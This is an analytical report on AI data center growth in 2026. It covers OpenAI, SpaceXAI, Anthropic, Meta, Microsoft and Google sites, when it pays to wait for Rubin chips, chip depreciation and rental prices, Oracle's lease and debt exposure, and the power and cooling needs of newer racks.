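OpenAI got most of its visible growth in 2026 by filling up the existing Abilene campus, even though its decision prompted talk of a move to new sites. According to Epoch AI, the campus quadrupled from 255,000 H100-equivalents in January to 1.02 million in November.

It had also begun work on the alternatives before the news from Abilene broke in March. Epoch AI's June list has seven Stargate sites besides Abilene. Oracle is the partner in Shackelford County (Texas), New Mexico, Michigan and Wisconsin; SoftBank in Milam County (Texas) and Lordstown (Ohio); and the technology company G42 in the Emirates. None had working chips in June, but the first recorded construction step at each site came between June 2025 and January 2026.

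According to the June list, the Emirates site will open in December 2026 with about 250,000 H100-equivalents, and Shackelford will open a month later with 310,000. The New Mexico site is planned to be the largest of the seven. The Milam County site belongs to SB Energy, a SoftBank company that develops data centers and power plants, and OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it had signed a 1.2 GW lease there. Most of these sites will open late enough to receive Rubin or newer chips, though the first buildings in Shackelford and the Emirates could still use Blackwell.

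OpenAI also uses chips at several of Microsoft's sites, including both Fairwaters. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute through long-term cloud contracts, so the chips stay in its fleet for years. A customer with such contracts can't easily have the chips replaced with newer ones, because the cloud company owns them and expects several years of rent. The customer gets newer chips by signing for new capacity, which may well be at another site.

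### The 8 GW lease in Ohio

On 17 August 2026 OpenAI announced by far its largest lease, for a campus that SB Energy will build, own and operate in Pike County, Ohio. The land includes the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which enriched uranium. Reports differed on the project's size, the length of the lease and what the first phase is, but the companies' own announcements resolve most of these differences.

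The campus OpenAI is leasing from SB Energy is planned to have 8 GW of IT power. Nvidia (2026) explains that SB Energy and SoftBank will build at least 10 GW of new generation, "which results in 8 IT-GW". The 10 GW in the headline of SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026) is the electricity supply, so it is consistent with the 8 GW figure. The ratio of electricity supply to IT power is 1.25, which is about what Epoch AI assumes for cooling and other overhead at an efficient operator.

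OpenAI and Nvidia both say the lease runs for 20 years. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gave the term as 10 years, which appears to be a mistake.

OpenAI (2026) expects the project's first 800 MW in 2028, largely using existing power infrastructure. Nvidia will provide credit support for the land, power and building shells for the initial 4.25 GW, and has an option on the remaining 3.75 GW. Nvidia did not state the value of this support in its announcement, but Techstrong IT, a trade publication, reported a commitment of up to $105 billion. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, and the campus will use only Nvidia's hardware.

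At full size, the campus would have nearly ten times the IT power of Abilene and about half as much as all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database combined have today. But construction is to continue until 2032, most of it depends on power plants and transmission lines that SB Energy has yet to build, and OpenAI says the project still needs permits, environmental reviews and financing. OpenAI will pay only for completed capacity as it becomes available. The lease is therefore good evidence of how much capacity OpenAI would like to have in 2030, but weak evidence of how much it will have.

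The plan combines a new site with repeated expansion. Its buildings will open between 2028 and 2032, a period that will span several generations of chips, and the lease will outlast all of them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang described the campus as long-lived infrastructure that OpenAI can upgrade "repeatedly with each new generation". He has an interest in selling those upgrades, but if he is right about the buildings, a company could adopt new chips without moving to a new site.

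### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI comes closest to the pattern of leaving an old site for a new one. It opened Colossus 1 in Memphis in August 2024, before Blackwell was shipping, so the first chips there must have been Hopper or older. The site reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, the same month that crews began clearing land for the second site, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Colossus 1 expanded once more, to about 280,000 H100-equivalents in July 2025. Epoch AI has no higher figure for it since, and the later growth was at Colossus 2.

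Colossus 2 has itself grown in stages. SpaceX's stock-market filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 chips and a second of 110,000 GB300 chips. Epoch AI thinks the first came online in October 2025 and the second in April 2026. By mid-June, SpaceXAI had added at least 220,000 more GB300 chips. Along the way, it added cooling equipment and a second building, and a third building is due in February 2027. It put the newer chips beside the older ones, which it left running.

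This was only a small change of generation, however. A GB300 is no faster than a GB200 in FP8, so each cluster of 110,000 chips provides the same 278,000 H100-equivalents. The latest addition does not seem to use Rubin chips either. Between Epoch AI's two November estimates, the site gained 300 MW and 363,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,200 per megawatt, which matches Blackwell.

The energy-data firm Cleanview reports, from the same filing, that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent capacity at both Colossus sites, and Epoch AI's June list shows Anthropic as the only user of Colossus 1. An older site with working power is evidently still valuable to another company, even when its owner is expanding elsewhere.

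### Anthropic and Amazon

Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, Anthropic's main site, is the best example of growth in one place. It took the record three times within ten months, each time because Amazon had finished more buildings on the same land. When the campus stood at 910 MW, satellite images in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* showed that buildings 17 and 18 had roofs, that cooling and generators were still being installed around them, and that the ground for buildings 19 to 32 was cleared but empty.

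Epoch AI names only Trainium2 as the chip at New Carlisle, but the newest buildings seem to hold a more efficient chip. By Epoch AI's figures, the first 910 MW provide about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The next 127 MW, which bring the site to Epoch AI's October estimate, provide about 1,040, as do the 888 MW that it projects by early 2028. Presumably Epoch AI assumes Trainium3 for the later buildings. If so, Amazon is already extending an existing campus with a newer generation of chips, which OpenAI chose not to do in Abilene.

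Amazon has been adding other sites at the same time. In October 2025 it said that Anthropic's Claude models were running on a million Trainium2 chips. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that these chips were spread over Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania, and that most of them did inference. According to Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site*, one of the Mississippi sites had 284 MW of IT power in July 2026 and should reach 683 MW in early 2028. However, Epoch AI marks Anthropic's use of the site as speculative.

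Epoch AI's June list has Anthropic as a user of six data centers, which include the two Colossus sites and have three owners. The list does not name outside users for Google's sites, so any capacity that Anthropic rents there would be in addition to these six. A lab that rents from this many suppliers has more sites partly because it buys compute from whoever has some to sell.

### Meta, Microsoft and Google

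At Meta, a new chip generation does coincide with a new site. The company has Blackwell chips at Prometheus and is building Hyperion for newer ones. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that the site will have 4.1 million H100-equivalents on 1,632 MW in early 2028. That is about 2,500 per megawatt, compared with 1,140 at Prometheus, and far more than Blackwell could deliver.

But Meta has not stopped work on the older site. Prometheus grew from 471 to 676 MW between Epoch AI's estimates of early October and late November, and should pass 1 GW in 2028. It may get there sooner, since the newsletter *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* reported in June that Meta was aiming for a gigawatt in the area by the end of 2026. Meta is also adding B300 chips at smaller sites. Epoch AI's *Meta Montgomery* shows the Alabama campus growing from 153 MW in July 2026 to 358 MW in early 2027,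 and the June list includes openings in Indiana, Idaho and Minnesota within three weeks of one another.

Microsoft doubled Fairwater Atlanta from about 370,000 H100-equivalents to 769,000 during 2026, while opening Fairwater Wisconsin with about 450,000. The two sites are linked, which makes the boundary between them less important. Atlanta's compute per megawatt matches that of Blackwell chips. Microsoft expects to double the Wisconsin site early in 2027 and then keep expanding it until it is the largest of all. Its new buildings in Abilene will open later that year, probably with Rubin chips. Microsoft is therefore extending one campus, starting another and taking over a third project at once, which is normal for a cloud company with customers in many places.

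Google has spread its chips more widely than anyone else. The June list has 17 Google sites, and 15 of them grow in at least two steps, including projected ones. The Omaha campus, for example, grows from 65,000 H100-equivalents to 320,000 in three expansions between May 2026 and July 2027. The largest Google site, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had 18,000 at the start of 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate for early November 2026 is 637,000. Google fills each building with whichever TPUs it is making at the time. For sites opening in early 2026, Epoch AI assumes a mixture of the sixth and seventh generations, so most of these campuses probably hold several generations already.

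### Larger sites, more sites, or new buildings on old land

Labs are building larger clusters and new sites at the same time, and the large developers treat the two as complements. The largest site in August 2024 had 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the largest in November 2026 had about 18 times as many, so the largest sites have not stopped growing. Part of that gain came from better chips, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has kept rising too.

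Today's capacity is best described as new buildings on land that was already in use. Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Abilene and most of Google's campuses grew this way, and nothing in Epoch AI's timelines for Abilene or Colossus 2 suggests that anyone there removed old chips to make room for new ones. There is much weaker evidence that companies choose a new site because a new chip is coming. The cases that fit are Colossus 2 after Colossus 1 and Hyperion after Prometheus, but in both the new site is also several times larger than the old one. A company that wants a much bigger campus may need more land and power than it can get next to its existing site, whichever chip it plans to buy.

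Gaps in the data could change the balance between the patterns. Epoch AI estimated that its June list covered only 26% of the world's AI compute as of March, compared with 46% now. Most of what is missing is probably in smaller sites, so a complete list would make the industry look more dispersed. But the rise from 86 tracked sites in September to 99 in November partly reflects Epoch AI's effort to find more sites, so it is not evidence of dispersal.

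We don't yet have a good test of how companies handle a large change of chip generation, because Rubin is so new. The third building at Colossus 2 and the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin are both due in February 2027, on campuses full of Blackwell chips. If Rubin goes into them, existing sites can take new chips without much trouble. If their owners install more Blackwell there and keep Rubin for sites like Hyperion, the case for a link between new chips and new sites will be much stronger.

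## When is it better to wait for the next chip?

Waiting makes sense when the time the older chips could run before the newer ones arrive is short compared with how long the lab will use whichever it buys. If the electricity comes later than the new chip, the lab loses no computing time by waiting. Most real decisions are less clear, but a little algebra is enough to settle them.

### The break-even time

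Suppose a lab has a site with power and can fill it today with chips that together perform r operations per second. If it waits for a delay D, it can fill the same site with chips that perform k times as many. By time H, counted from today, the early buyer has done rH operations. The late buyer has had only H − D to work in, and has done kr(H − D). The totals are equal when

rH = kr(H − D), which gives H = kD ÷ (k − 1)

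Rubin delivers 2.2 times as much FP8 compute per watt as Blackwell, so k = 2.2. If waiting for Rubin delays the site by one year, the break-even horizon H is 2.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.8 years. A lab that cares only about the next 18 months should therefore buy Blackwell. Over four years, the early buyer gets four site-years of Blackwell, while the late buyer gets three site-years of Rubin, equivalent to 6.6 site-years of Blackwell.

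The formula compares total compute, but compute can't be stored, so the early buyer's first year counts only if it had useful work for the chips then. For one very large training run that starts after the new chips arrive, the late buyer is ahead immediately because its site is 2.2 times as fast.

If electricity reaches the site late, at time P, the older chips can't start before then, so their head start shrinks from D to D − P. The table gives the break-even time, counted from the day the older chips could start, for several head starts. It uses the central estimate of Rubin's gain and the lowest estimate based on published rack powers.

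| Head start of the older chip | Break-even if k = 2.2 | Break-even if k = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 44 months | 56 months |
| 12 months | 22 months | 28 months |
| 6 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| 3 months | 5.5 months | 7 months |
| none | immediately | immediately |

In the last row, power arrives at the same time as the new chip or after it. Either chip would start running on the same day, so even a lab in a hurry gains nothing from buying the older one unless it is much cheaper or the newer one is sold out. The Abilene expansion, with power due in mid-2027, was close to this case.

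### Smooth improvement and sudden steps

In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked when an astronomer with a fixed budget and a long calculation should put off buying a computer. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and assumed smooth growth.

Let g be the continuous rate of improvement, so that a computer bought after a wait s is e^(gs) times as fast as today's. A job that would take time N on today's machine then finishes at

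finish time = s + N × e^(−gs)

Waiting a day delays the start of a run by a day, but it also shortens the run because chips improve. If chip performance grows at a rate g, each day of waiting shortens the run by g times its length. The two effects cancel when the run would take 1/g, so that is the best time to start. A run that would already take less than 1/g should start now. If performance doubles every 18 months, 1/g is 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26 months.

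Gottbrath and colleagues describe an astronomer whose job would take 41.2 months on current hardware. The astronomer should wait a year, then buy a computer and run the job in 26 months, finishing about three months sooner than by starting immediately. The saving is small even though the example was chosen to favor waiting. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the argument for scientific computing, with waiting worthwhile only for jobs that would take more than 2.17 years, and adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

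*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) analyzes AI training with a fixed deadline instead of a fixed amount of work. If a lab wants the most compute by time T and buys its chips at time s, its total is proportional to e^(gs) × (T − s). This total is largest when T − s = 1/g, the same threshold as before. The paper then adds to g the growth rates of other things that improve while a lab waits.

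| What improves during the wait | g, per year | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware per dollar | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

In a later update, Epoch AI estimated the limit on training time at 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of about 6 to 14 months, based on hardware improving 1.35-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold. It also found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around 2027.

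These limits apply to the length of a training run, and most of the factors that shorten them don't affect when a lab should buy chips. A better algorithm usually runs on old chips as well as new ones, so a lab can benefit without delaying its purchase. Rising budgets are no reason to wait either. Sevilla and colleagues showed that budget growth doesn't affect the limit if a lab can add hardware during a run, because it can spend this year's money on this year's chips and next year's money on next year's. The remaining factor is hardware improvement. At 1.35-fold a year, 1/g is about 3.3 years, so if chips improved smoothly, a lab that expected to use them for less than three years should never wait.

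But accelerators improve in steps. A lab that waits gains nothing until the next chip arrives, so the only sensible dates to buy are today and the day that chip becomes available. If Rubin's 2.2-fold gain were spread evenly over the two years between the large-scale deployments of Blackwell and Rubin, the break-even time would always be about 2.5 years. Because the gain comes all at once, it is 44 months just after a launch and 5.5 months when the next launch is three months away.

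Sevilla and colleagues mention the steps between chip generations in a footnote and expect them to shift the best training length by only a few months. This is reasonable for their question, but a few months can decide which generation a data center should install, because they can determine whether it opens before or after Rubin is available.

### What the simple comparison leaves out

The value of k depends on what is scarce. If electricity limits the site, k is the gain per watt, 2.2. If money is the limit, k is the gain per dollar, which is probably smaller because newer chips cost more. For example, if filling a gigawatt with Rubin cost 20% more than filling it with Blackwell, k would fall to 1.8, and a lab that waited a year would take 2.2 years to catch up. Large buyers negotiate their prices privately, so outsiders can't reliably estimate the actual difference.

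Buying chips now or waiting for the next generation is a sharp trade-off only when both generations would use the same megawatts. A lab with spare power at other sites may not have to choose, since it can buy Blackwell now and Rubin next year without the older chips using power the newer ones need.

The delay D lasts until the lab's own chips are working, which can be many months after the first shipments, and longer for a customer far back in the queue. Every month of extra delay adds about 1.8 months to the break-even time. New hardware can also arrive later than planned, as reportedly happened with the Kyber rack. A lab that had left a powered site empty for Kyber would have lost more than a year of computing.

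When labs compete, an hour of computing this year may be worth more than an hour next year. Suppose an hour after the delay is worth a fraction f of what it is worth today, and both sets of chips work for the same number of years. The late buyer then earns k × f times as much per hour as the early buyer, so waiting is better only if k × f is greater than 1. With k = 2.2, f has to be above about 45%.

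The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so after a year a cluster of fixed size is only a fifth as large relative to the frontier. If its value fell as fast, f would be 0.2 and buying now would clearly be better than waiting. Its value probably falls more slowly, because a cluster that is no longer among the largest can still earn income from inference, and that income need not fall nearly as fast. A cloud company that rents out chips at steady prices has more reason to wait for the next generation than a lab that wants to release the strongest model first.

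Some evidence suggests that labs think more about releasing late than about hardware efficiency. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests the 2022 model against actual training times. In a reply, a defender of the model concedes that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expects a limit of roughly a year on training time to hold.

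Finally, a lab may be able to secure the land and power now and choose the chips later. For example, suppose a lab has a site with power today and cares about the next 24 months. A new chip is due in six months, but there is a 50% chance that it will be a year late. One unit is the old chips' output in a month.

- If the lab buys old chips now, it gets 24 units.
- If it commits to the new chip whatever happens, it gets 2.2 × 18 = 39.6 units when the chip is on time and 2.2 × 6 = 13.2 when it is late, an average of 26.4.
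- If it waits six months and buys old chips when the new one turns out to be late, it gets 39.6 or 18 units, an average of 28.8.

In this example, the lab's freedom to change its mind is worth as much as the gain from committing to the new chip instead of buying now. The lab has that freedom only if the building can take either generation and the older chips are still for sale.

### What older chips are still worth

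The break-even formula assumes that the early buyer leaves the old chips in place. If it could sell or move them when the new generation arrived, it would have both the head start and the new chips. The cost would be whatever value the old chips had lost, plus the work of replacing them. Whether to wait therefore depends heavily on how fast chips lose value.

Accountants have to guess how long equipment will stay useful, because depreciation spreads its cost over that period. Servers bought for $30 billion cost $5 billion a year over six years, or $10 billion a year over three. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* reports that the large technology companies write their AI chips down over five or six years. Meta's 2025 profit of $60.5 billion included $2.6 billion that came from assuming longer lives for servers and network equipment. Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge*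 reports that Amazon, by contrast, cut its assumption from six years to five, which cost it $889 million in the first nine months of 2025.

The investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called the longer depreciation lives a common form of fraud. He argued that Nvidia's product cycle is two to three years and estimated that the industry would understate its depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, summarizes a reply from the research firm Alpine Macro: better software has made Nvidia's A100 two to three times as fast as when it was released in 2020, and inference often doesn't need the latest hardware. Google still fully uses its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs.

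Burry confuses the time until a better chip exists with the time until the old one stops being worth running. Once a company has paid for a chip, it should keep running it as long as the chip's income exceeds the cost of electricity, space and upkeep. Physical wear doesn't seem to be the limit either. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that the big cloud companies retired earlier Nvidia chips after seven to nine years. At one university computing center, staff replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year, though these rates come from only six failed cards.

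The accounting may still overstate profits. Zeoli argues that a chip earns most of its money early in its life, while depreciation is charged equally each year. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, also finds the assumed lives not unreasonable, but sees a problem in American accounting rules, which don't require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately and apply a changed estimate only to future years.

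The same chip can have a shorter economic life at a site that is short of power. If new chips are available and the site has no spare electricity, every megawatt that runs Blackwell could provide 2.2 times as much compute by running the new chips instead. When new chips are scarce, the old ones stay useful because customers can't get anything better.

Rental prices suggest that the second situation has prevailed in 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports prices from the data firm Silicon Data, and *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports prices from Ornn, a trading platform for computing capacity. The list prices of the cloud provider Nebius come from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, and the mid-October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The B200 is a Blackwell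 chip.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | H100, per hour | B200, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Silicon Data | just under $2 | just under $5 |
| Early August | Silicon Data | close to $3 | $5.50–5.80 |
| 7 September | Ornn | $3.28 | $6.75 |
| 1 October | Nebius list price | $4.50 | $8.50 |
| Mid-October | completed transactions | $2.74 | – |
| Mid-October | median advertised price | $3.53 | – |

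Both sources report that rents rose, but their figures differ. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, puts the rise for the H100 at 35% since January. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54% from the same data. The second article may mix up two measures, because it presents increases of 9% to 143% as growth since January, while Asianet Newsable uses that range for the amount by which rents exceeded a six-year straight-line decline. Rents also fell by about 23% early in the year before they recovered, so the size of the rise depends on the starting date.

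At Ornn's September prices, a B200 cost about twice as much to rent as an H100. Judging by the GB200, a Blackwell chip does about two and a half times as much FP8 arithmetic as an H100, so customers were paying roughly 20% more per operation to use the four-year-old H100. This suggests they couldn't get as many Blackwell chips as they wanted.

High rents also make it expensive to leave a powered site empty. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 rented out around the clock brings in about $24,000 a year, before electricity and other costs. By comparison, the original Abilene campus cost an estimated $31,000 per H100-equivalent. A customer that signs for hundreds of thousands of chips pays much less than the hourly rate, but even at half that rate, starting a year earlier would bring in about $12,000 per H100 before those costs.

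Even so, a Blackwell chip bought today may not hold its value. The rental prices come from a small and volatile part of the market. Ornn's H100 price, for example, rose 22% in a single month. If Rubin arrives in large numbers in 2027, the shortage that keeps up the prices of older chips could ease just when labs want to replace their Blackwell chips.

### The Colossus 1 lease

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to lease all of Colossus 1, an older site, to Anthropic. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 MW of capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal*. Musk said SpaceX had already moved its own training to Colossus 2. Anthropic used the capacity mainly for inference and immediately raised usage limits on its coding product.

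The age of the chips was probably not the main reason SpaceX could spare them. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* points to the site's mixture of chip types. In the usual method of training, all chips must finish a step before any begins the next, so the slowest ones hold up the rest. A mixed site can still answer users' questions with little loss, because one question doesn't have to wait for another. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX also had trouble with delays in the connection between Colossus 1 and its other data centers.

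Adding a new generation of chips to an old site can therefore make the site less useful for training, even while all its chips work. Colossus 1 is fairly good evidence that a lab may prefer a uniform cluster for its largest runs, but weak evidence that chips become obsolete quickly.

The price roughly shows how valuable the older site still was. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports from SpaceX's stock-market filing that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a discount in the first two months. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times what SpaceX's AI division reportedly earned in the first three months of 2026. But the agreement also covers capacity at Colossus 2, so dividing the payment by the number of chips at Colossus 1 wouldn't give an accurate price per chip.

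The companies have since enlarged the deal. According to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026), Anthropic could pay up to $120.5 billion by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity in December 2026.

Most of that sum is not guaranteed. Musk described the original lease as a 180-day commitment and said SpaceX had asked for the short term so that it could take the capacity back (The Tech Portal, *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX's Colossus AI lease with Anthropic*, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors compared the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) and found that either side can now give 90 days' notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other. Anthropic could therefore leave both agreements by the end of May 2027, about when it might be able to rent Rubin chips in quantity elsewhere. SpaceX would then have to find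 another tenant or use the chips itself.

### Who bears the loss

When better chips appear, whoever has committed to the old ones for longest bears the loss. A tenant with a short lease can leave, and the owner then has to rent the chips out again at the going rate, but a tenant with a long lease has to keep paying the agreed price for chips it would rather replace. The owner is then protected as long as the tenant can pay.

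The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity* cites a November 2026 Bloomberg report that Microsoft had declined to renew a 2023 contract for older Nvidia chips that no longer met its needs, leaving Oracle with the chips. Infobae's *Microsoft deja de utilizar servidores de Oracle* (2026) reports that Microsoft was also reviewing more than $80 billion of commitments to rent capacity from other companies, and that the consultancy Gartner warned that newer chips could force large write-downs.

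Oracle answered that demand for older chips was strong. In September it had reported that customers renewed or took over expiring contracts at prices 20% higher. Exame's *Microsoft encerra gradualmente acordo de nuvem para IA com Oracle* (2026) adds that most of those chips were at least four years old. The 20% figure covers only contracts up for renewal in one quarter, and it may not include the capacity Microsoft gave up.

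Oracle bears risk on both the buildings and the chips because, as in Abilene, it rents the buildings and owns the chips. In November 2025 it had $248 billion of additional lease commitments, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years, according to TechRadar's *Oracle reportedly signs major huge cloud data center deals*. Chips with an assumed life of six years would need replacing at least twice during such a lease. Oracle also had $523 billion of contracted future revenue, but it expected more than half of that from OpenAI, according to *The AI race is getting monstrously expensive. Can Oracle afford it?* (Hoffman, 2026). If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe the rent and would have to find new customers for a very large number of aging chips at once.

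An owner can reasonably plan further ahead for a building than for a chip. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* reports that Microsoft now assumes its data centers will last 25 years instead of 15. That is long enough for about four sets of chips. Microsoft can also pay for replacements with money from its other businesses. Oracle has had to borrow, and it owed $125.34 billion at the end of August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Oracle Stock Under Pressure From Existing $125B Debt*. In the fiscal year that ended in May, Oracle's operations brought in $32 billion, and it spent almost $56 billion on capital projects.

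The rating agency S&P downgraded Oracle in July to one step above junk, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*. In November Oracle sold $10 billion of bonds at interest rates from 7% to 8.65%. Investors offered to buy almost four times as many bonds as Oracle was selling, so it can still raise money. But the last of the bonds mature in 2046, so Oracle will be paying for this round of construction long after the current chips are out of use.

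Hindustan Times' *Oracle’s Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit* reported in April 2026, citing unnamed sources, that lenders balked at financing the Abilene expansion with Oracle as the tenant, so Crusoe leased it to Microsoft. Many institutions cap how much they lend against a single company, and several had reached their cap with Oracle. This supports the financing explanation that Bloomberg's sources had given first. It would also explain why Oracle could not go ahead with another customer after OpenAI declined, since Oracle would still have been the tenant whatever the chip or customer.

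## Why do new chips often need new buildings?

A building that lasts 25 years can hold several sets of chips only if its power supply, cooling and floor suit each new set. A site with spare megawatts can still be unable to run new chips, because a data hall has to power and cool each rack, and each generation of racks uses more electricity and gives off more heat. Some upgrades are harder than others. Moving from Hopper to Blackwell meant adding liquid cooling to air-cooled halls, and the Kyber rack planned for Rubin Ultra needs a different kind of electrical supply. Moving from Blackwell to Rubin, the change at issue in Abilene, is much easier.

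### Power per rack

AC in the table is the alternating current that comes from the grid, and DC is the direct current that chips use.

| Generation | Rack power | Cooling | Supply to the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | about 40 kW | usually air | AC |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 120–150 kW | mostly liquid, some air | AC |
| Rubin | 180–240 kW | liquid | AC, or 800-volt DC as an option |
| Kyber, as announced | 600–660 kW | liquid | 800-volt DC |

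The Hopper figure comes from a short Russian news report, *Только одна стойка ускорителей Nvidia Kyber Ultra NVL576 будет потреблять 600 кВт* (2026), and varies with how many servers an operator puts in each rack. For Rubin, *Inside the 800VDC Revolution*, a SemiAnalysis study by Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang (2026), gives 180 to 220 kW, and server makers allow slightly more. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* gives a target of 330 kW for racks of this class, but that is probably the maximum for the power equipment, not what a Rubin rack draws.

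Suppose a row in a Blackwell hall has ten rack positions and 1.4 MW, enough for ten GB200 racks at 140 kW each. The same supply can run six Rubin racks at 225 kW or two Kyber racks at 600 kW. Either option leaves floor space empty but still uses most of the row's power, which is scarcer than floor space. The difficulty is that the cables, breakers and pipes in the last few meters to each rack are sized for 140 kW, while the new racks need 225 or 600 kW.

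An owner can also avoid the dense racks by using smaller servers. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* lists an eight-chip Rubin server that draws about 24 kW, so a rack position with 50 kW could take two. But these servers still need liquid cooling, and each has only eight chips in its scale-up domain, which is a disadvantage for the largest models.

### Cooling and weight

In an air-cooled hall, fans blow cold air through the servers. In a liquid-cooled one, coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, and a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers, passes the heat to the building's own water loop. The flow each rack needs is

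flow = heat ÷ (specific heat of the coolant × temperature rise)

If the coolant is water and warms by 10°C, a 140 kW rack needs about 200 liters a minute, a 225 kW rack about 320 and a 600 kW rack about 860. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* specifies a coolant distribution unit that can remove 1,800 kW, enough for eight 225 kW Rubin racks or three 600 kW Kyber racks. If the hall's total power stays the same, its total heat does too, so the outdoor cooling plant may be adequate even when the pipes inside are not.

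Rubin's coolant temperature makes the move from Blackwell easier. NVIDIA specifies an inlet temperature of 45°C, and outdoor air is nearly always colder than that. Hashrate Index notes that sites in most climates can therefore do without chillers, the refrigeration machines that cool water below the outdoor temperature. Where operators do use chillers, raising the water temperature by one degree cuts the chillers' energy cost by roughly 4%, according to TechRadar. Manish AI, a technical blog, treats the 45°C supply as a relaxation of Blackwell's cooling requirements. A plant that can deliver the cooler water Blackwell needs should also be able to deliver warmer water for Rubin.

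NVIDIA advertises that the Rubin rack fits "seamlessly" into existing liquid-cooled data centers. That is optimistic, since each rack needs more power, but the claim is broadly credible. StorageReview reported that the GB300 and Rubin would use the same rack footprint.

Weight is mostly a problem in older buildings. A Rubin rack weighs about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes), according to Hashrate Index. Its load on a footprint of 0.6 by 1.2 meters is about 2.5 tonnes per square meter. Malcolm Ferguson of the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise compares a modern rack to a Ford F-150 pickup truck in Bisnow's *Retrofits Of Older Data Centers Are Not Part Of Developers' AI Playbook*, and says older data centers were not built for such loads.

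### The change to 800 volts

The case for a higher voltage follows from two formulas:

current = power ÷ voltage

heat lost in a conductor = current² × resistance

Inside today's racks, copper bars carry power to the computers at 54 volts. At that voltage, a GB200 rack needs about 2,600 amperes, a Rubin rack about 4,200 and a Kyber rack about 11,000. At 800 volts, the Kyber rack needs only 750 amperes, and the same conductor would lose about 220 times less power. Engineers use much of this gain to make the copper thinner. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a 1 MW rack at around 50 volts would need about 200 kg of copper bars.

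Rack space is also a limit. A GB200 rack already has up to eight shelves of power supplies. NVIDIA calculates that at Kyber's scale such shelves could take up 64 rack units, the standard measure of rack height. GIGABYTE's Rubin rack is 48 units tall, so the shelves would leave no room for the computers.

NVIDIA says 54-volt distribution starts to reach its physical limits at about 200 kW per rack, which is roughly what a Rubin rack draws. But Bontigui and colleagues conclude that an ordinary AC supply can still feed a Rubin rack, so 800 volts is optional for this generation. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026) predicted that adoption of 800 volts would start to rise after Rubin Ultra's launch in late 2027 and become widespread in 2028. That forecast came out ten days before SemiAnalysis reported the delay to Kyber, so its dates may be too early.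 But *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* (Tu, 2026) reported that suppliers in Taiwan did not expect the problem to change Nvidia's chip roadmap.

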